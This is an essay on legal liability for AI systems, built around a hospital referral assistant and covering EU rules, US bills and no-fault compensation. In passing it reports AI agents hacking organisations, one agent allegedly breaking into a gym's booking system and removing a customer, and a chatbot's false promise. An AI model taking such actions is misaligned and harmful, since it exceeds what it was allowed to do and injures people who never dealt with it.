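The AI Act assigns duties before anyone is hurt. A "provider" develops an AI model or system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name. In the referral case, the developer is the provider of the model, the integrator is the provider of the assistant, and the hospital deploys it. The strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which would probably include the referral assistant as a medical device.

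| Role | Main duties | When they apply |
|---|---|---|
| Provider of a general-purpose model (the developer) | Document the model and tell companies that build on it what it can and cannot do | Since 2 August 2025, with enforcement by the Commission since 2 August 2026 |
| Provider of a high-risk system (the integrator) | Manage risks, test the system, design it for human oversight, monitor it after sale and report serious incidents | From 2 December 2027 for listed uses, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices |
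| Deployer of a high-risk system (the hospital) | Follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, keep its logs and suspend it if it appears dangerous | The same dates |
| Anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system or sells it under their own name | All the duties of its provider | The same dates |

The EU planned to apply most of the high-risk duties from August 2026 but then postponed them. The last row could apply to the hospital if, for example, it adapted the assistant to rank children's letters when the integrator had designed it only for adults' letters. The threshold for general-purpose models is much higher. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that fine-tunes one normally becomes its provider only if it uses more than a third of the computing power used for the original training. The integrator almost certainly would not use that much.

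Two of the Act's duties would have addressed weaknesses in the referral case. Deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A hospital that gave a clinician an hour for forty letters would find it hard to claim it had met this duty, and the hospital, not the clinician, would be in breach. The integrator and its suppliers must also agree in writing on the information and technical access the integrator needs. Notice of updates is an obvious item to include, but the Act leaves the details to the parties.

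The Act mainly helps someone deciding whether to trust the assistant by letting a regulator demand documents that patients will never see. The Act gives patients no right to compensation. People affected by certain listed uses of AI, including emergency triage, will be able to ask the deployer to explain the system's role in a decision. A patient whose referral goes through an assistant that is high-risk only as a medical device may not have that right.

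### Acceptable risk and trustworthiness

One of the Act's stated purposes is to promote trustworthy AI. In *Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence and the European Union AI Act* (2024), Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt argue that the EU has confused trustworthiness with acceptable risk. After reviewing research on trust and AI in the public sector, they conclude that the EU has a simplistic idea of trust and oversells what its law can achieve. Citizens may end up trusting AI systems too much or too little.

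The two notions differ. Suppose the referral assistant misses one urgent letter in a hundred and clinicians miss two. A regulator could reasonably accept that risk for the health service as a whole. But the assistant can still serve one group of patients badly, and those patients never agreed to bear the extra risk so that others could be seen sooner. The regulator also can't tell from the overall figure whether the integrator would admit a mistake. For many listed uses, the company that sells the system assesses for itself whether the system complies.

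The charge undermines the Act's language more than its duties. A law can require the integrator to keep records and report serious incidents, though it cannot make the integrator care about patients. Those records would help a hospital or regulator judge whether trust was justified, even if the Act had never used the word "trustworthy".

### Defective software

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that go on sale or into service after 9 December 2026. Axios expects the directive to make it easier to get compensation for harm caused by defective commercial AI software. The directive treats software as a product, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud, but exempts free open-source software supplied outside a business.

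The integrator would be liable as the maker of the assistant. If the developer's model made the assistant defective, the developer would also be liable, as the maker of a component. The patient could then claim the full amount from either company, and neither could use a contract to exclude its liability to the patient. National law and the contract between the companies would largely determine how they split the compensation, so the developer could still lose its incentive to test, as in the worked example.

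The directive also covers updates, which the Commission had identified as a problem in 2020. A manufacturer can normally defend itself by showing that the defect did not exist when the product went on sale. It cannot do so if the defect came from a software update within its control, including one that someone else supplies with its consent. The integrator therefore could not avoid liability by showing that the assistant had worked properly for months.

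The patient would also get help with evidence. If the patient presents a plausible case, a court can order a company to disclose what it knows, and must presume a defect if the company refuses. The court must also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the patient shows that the defect or link is likely. This partly addresses the Future of Life Institute's complaint that victims cannot prove what companies keep secret.

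The directive covers death, physical and medically recognised psychological injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not discrimination or purely financial loss. In most countries a manufacturer can avoid liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. This defence may be important for language models. The directive concerns makers and suppliers, so a claim that the hospital used the assistant carelessly still depends on national law.

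In 2022 the Commission had proposed a separate AI Liability Directive for such claims. It would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the AI's output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. The patient can therefore bring a claim more easily against the integrator, whom the patient has never heard of, than against the hospital.

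The directive gives the patient a reason to expect compensation if injured, and some reason to expect the companies to be careful, since they know they may have to pay. It provides no evidence about how well the assistant works.

### Excuses that courts and legislators have rejected

Under California's AB 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system cannot defend a claim by asserting that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can still raise other defences, including that they could not have foreseen the harm or that someone else was at fault. If the referral case happened in California, the hospital could not blame the assistant's autonomy, but it could blame the developer for failing to announce the update. The companies would have to discuss what people did, though the patient could not tell from AB 316 which company would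 pay.

In June 2026 a German court held Google liable for the AI-written summaries above its search results. Schneier (2026) reports in *AI and Liability* that the court rejected the arguments that users could check the summaries and knew not to trust AI blindly. It treated the summaries as "above all an expression of Google's business activities". The ruling concerns published statements, so it would not settle a medical case. But the integrator's licence relies on a similar argument when it requires a clinician to check every suggestion, and the court's reasoning suggests that a company cannot always pass responsibility to the reader.

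Schneier also discusses a 2024 Canadian case in which Air Canada's chatbot promised a customer a discount. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and lost. He concludes that the law should treat an AI agent as an agent of whoever deploys it, as it does with a human employee. Otherwise companies would have an incentive to replace people with machines whose mistakes they would not have to pay for. He also discusses a plan by Visa and OpenAI for agents that make purchases, and asks why anyone would trust the system if Visa did not accept responsibility for unwanted ones.

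Schneier's rule gives customers a defendant they can easily find, which is valuable to someone deciding whether to use a service. In the referral case that defendant would be the hospital, which cannot repair the model. The rule would improve the model only if the hospital could recover its losses from companies further up the chain or threaten to stop using the assistant.

### Three bills in Congress

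None of three recent American proposals on liability for AI has become law.

| Proposal | Who would be liable | For what |
|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act (Durbin and Hawley, 2025) | Developers, and deployers who substantially modify or intentionally misuse a system | Harm from defective design, failure to warn and similar product faults |
| AI Agent Accountability Act (Hawley and Murphy, 2026) | Developers and operators of AI agents | Hacking by an agent |
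| CLAIM Act (Trahan, 2026) | Developers | Harm by their agents, even if the developer took reasonable care |

The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AI LEAD Act* includes a title on "unconscionable liability limitations", which addresses contract terms that can undo a liability rule. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025), a deployer could ask a court to dismiss a claim if the developer was available and solvent. The developer, which can change the product, would then normally pay, and a hospital that deployed the product would be a backup source of compensation for patients if the developer had disappeared or gone bankrupt.

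Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy proposed amending the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, in October 2026, after AI agents had hacked several organisations, including Hugging Face. According to a Taiwanese news report, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), an operator would be liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause damage by hacking. A developer would be liable if it knew or should have known that the agent could hack and had not put reasonable safeguards in place. Both could face criminal penalties, and Murphy said that executives might go to prison.

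A minor Australian incident shows how these tests would work. Axios reports that a man told his AI agent to get him a place in a fully booked fitness class. The agent allegedly broke into the gym's booking system and removed another customer. Under these tests, the man would probably not be liable, because he had no idea what the agent would do. The developer would have a weaker defence because developers now know that their models can hack, and its liability would depend on whether its safeguards were reasonable.

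Representative Lori Trahan's draft would make that question unnecessary. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that the draft would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. Reasonable care would be no defence, according to *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026). The displaced customer would therefore have a simpler claim, as would other people who never chose to deal with the agent and had no chance to judge whether it deserved trust.

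### Whether existing law is enough

The Trump administration argues that existing liability law would work better than new rules for AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that making creators liable for what they build was the best guarantee of safety. On 9 October, after Anthropic disclosed another incident, the White House's Super Intelligence Force demanded that companies report incidents immediately and repair any harm. Eastland (2026) notes in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that the Force did not specify the consequences for companies that fail to comply.

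Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, told Bloomberg that agents could do things that would be crimes if a person did them, "and yet no one could be liable under current law", as Stanciuc reports. The main hacking law requires intent, and in the fitness-class case no human intended to hack anything. Paul Ohm of Georgetown University made the same point to a Senate hearing, but he also praised the common law for adapting old principles to new situations. According to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), he thought state tort law and the ban on unfair trade practices could support civil claims.

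Ryan Calo told Axios that courts are unlikely to hold AI makers strictly liable under current law if judges see AI as socially useful. Claimants would then have to prove negligence, and nobody has settled what reasonable care involves in AI. Calo still expects negligence claims to push companies towards better testing, as they have in computer security.

Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, questions whether negligence is an adequate basis for liability if even reasonable care cannot remove the risk to third parties. Under a negligence rule, people harmed by a company that took reasonable care bear their own losses. The Conversation's *The Legal Standard of "Strict Liability" Could Help Rein in AI* (2026) argues for shifting that risk to the companies that hope to earn vast revenues from AI. LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that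 Ohm would do so for serious physical injury and death. The Future of Life Institute's model bill is limited to catastrophic harm from the most powerful systems.

Herbosch argues that AI mostly resembles traditional products and that tort law needs only specific adjustments, whereas others think AI has outgrown the law. One adjustment would be to treat inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect. In much American law, manufacturing defects bring strict liability, but someone claiming a design defect usually has to show that a reasonable alternative existed. A patient could then base a claim on the model having learned from too few letters like theirs, without having to propose a better model.

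The two sides partly have different harms in mind. A patient physically injured by a commercial product has a recognisable claim, and courts have begun to accept such claims about AI. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* cites *Garcia v. Character.AI*, in which a court let a product-liability claim proceed against a chatbot's developer. Hacking that no human intended fits existing law much less well. Weil's warning is persuasive about criminal law, but it does not show that most people injured by AI have no remedy.

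Regulation can supply the standard of care that Calo finds missing, so treating liability as an alternative to regulation is also a mistake. Under the EU's new directive, a court presumes that a product is defective if it breaches a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the injury in question. If a regulator had required a retest after every model update, the patient would need to prove only that nobody ran one and that this kind of injury followed. Without such a rule, each court has to decide from conflicting expert evidence what a careful company would have done, and it may be years before a hospital can rely on the answer.

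### Chains of agents

All these rules assume that a court can find out which company's system did what. Srinivasan argues that this assumption fails when one AI agent chooses others to help with a task. For example, the scheduling agent may call a bed-management agent, which calls a transport company's agent. No person chose this combination, and the hospital may not know that the third agent was involved. If the interaction between the three harms the patient, several legal doctrines become hard to apply.

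Product liability treats a finished product as an assembly of components that somebody selected. Here the scheduling agent selected them while running, so it is unclear whether its developer counts as the assembler. Employers' liability for their employees, which lawyers sometimes extend to AI agents, requires a principal who authorised the action, and authority becomes hard to trace once agents pass work between companies. A court could hold several companies jointly liable, but to divide the damages it would need to know what each agent contributed, which most systems do not record. AB 316 stops all three companies from blaming the AI, but does not settle which of them must pay.

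Srinivasan proposes that regulators require a log at every handoff between agents, recording each agent's instructions, output and developer. Each agent would also need a verifiable identity, because even a complete log is of little use if nobody knows who made the agents in it. Srinivasan adds that legislators should decide how to allocate liability. They could make every developer liable for all of the harm, divide liability by fault, or presume that the developer of the coordinating agent bears primary responsibility unless that developer proves otherwise.

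The presumption looks most promising given the worked example. Dividing liability among three developers could leave each with too small a share to justify a precaution. The coordinating agent's developer can decide which other agents it may call and refuse those without a known maker, so a larger share of liability would give that developer a reason to choose carefully. The patient would also know which developer to pursue first.

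*Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (Farrar, 2026) describes a Harvard group's proposal to sort AI systems much as medieval English law sorted animals. The scheme classifies a system by how dangerous it is and whether it has an accountable owner. A chatbot run by a city government is like a small pet dog. A system that ranks emergency patients is like a dangerous dog, which needs closer regulation but has an owner who can pay. Dangerous systems with no identifiable owner are like wolves. On this approach, the lack of an owner is itself a danger, because nobody can stop the system or compensate the people it hurts. A hospital could apply the idea now by refusing to let its scheduling agent deal with agents whose owners it cannot identify.

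### Compensation without a culprit

Some AI errors are so unlike human ones that a careful developer could not have predicted them. In an experiment published in 2014, Ian Goodfellow and colleagues altered a photograph of a panda in ways people could not see, and an image classifier then identified it as a gibbon with 99% confidence. They designed the alteration to cause an error, but comparable errors also occur by accident. Developers can know that their model will sometimes fail in bizarre ways without knowing which inputs will make it fail. If several companies shaped the model, a victim may spend years trying to find out which one was careless, even though none of them was.

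This is the strongest argument for paying compensation without having to find anyone to blame. A fund could pay the patient at once while investigators kept looking for carelessness, and it could then recover the money from any company they found responsible.

New Zealand's accident compensation scheme, which Winikoff took as his model, covers injuries caused by medical treatment, including a failure to treat someone in time. The patient in the referral case would have to show that the delay caused an injury, and that the underlying illness was not wholly or substantially the cause. It would not matter whether the error began with the developer or the clinician. The scheme excludes injuries that result solely from decisions about how to allocate resources, so a patient who waited six weeks only because the hospital had too few specialists would receive nothing. In return for this cover, people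 generally give up the right to sue for compensation.

A fund protects someone who relies on the assistant against part of the loss, but gives them no reason to expect fewer errors. If the levy is fixed, the fund also removes the developer's financial reason to run the £5,000 test. A fund could restore that incentive by charging each company according to the injuries associated with its products. It would then need to record which products were involved in each claim, though not who was at fault. If it published those records, hospitals would have figures on how often each assistant harmed patients, collected by a body with no products to sell.
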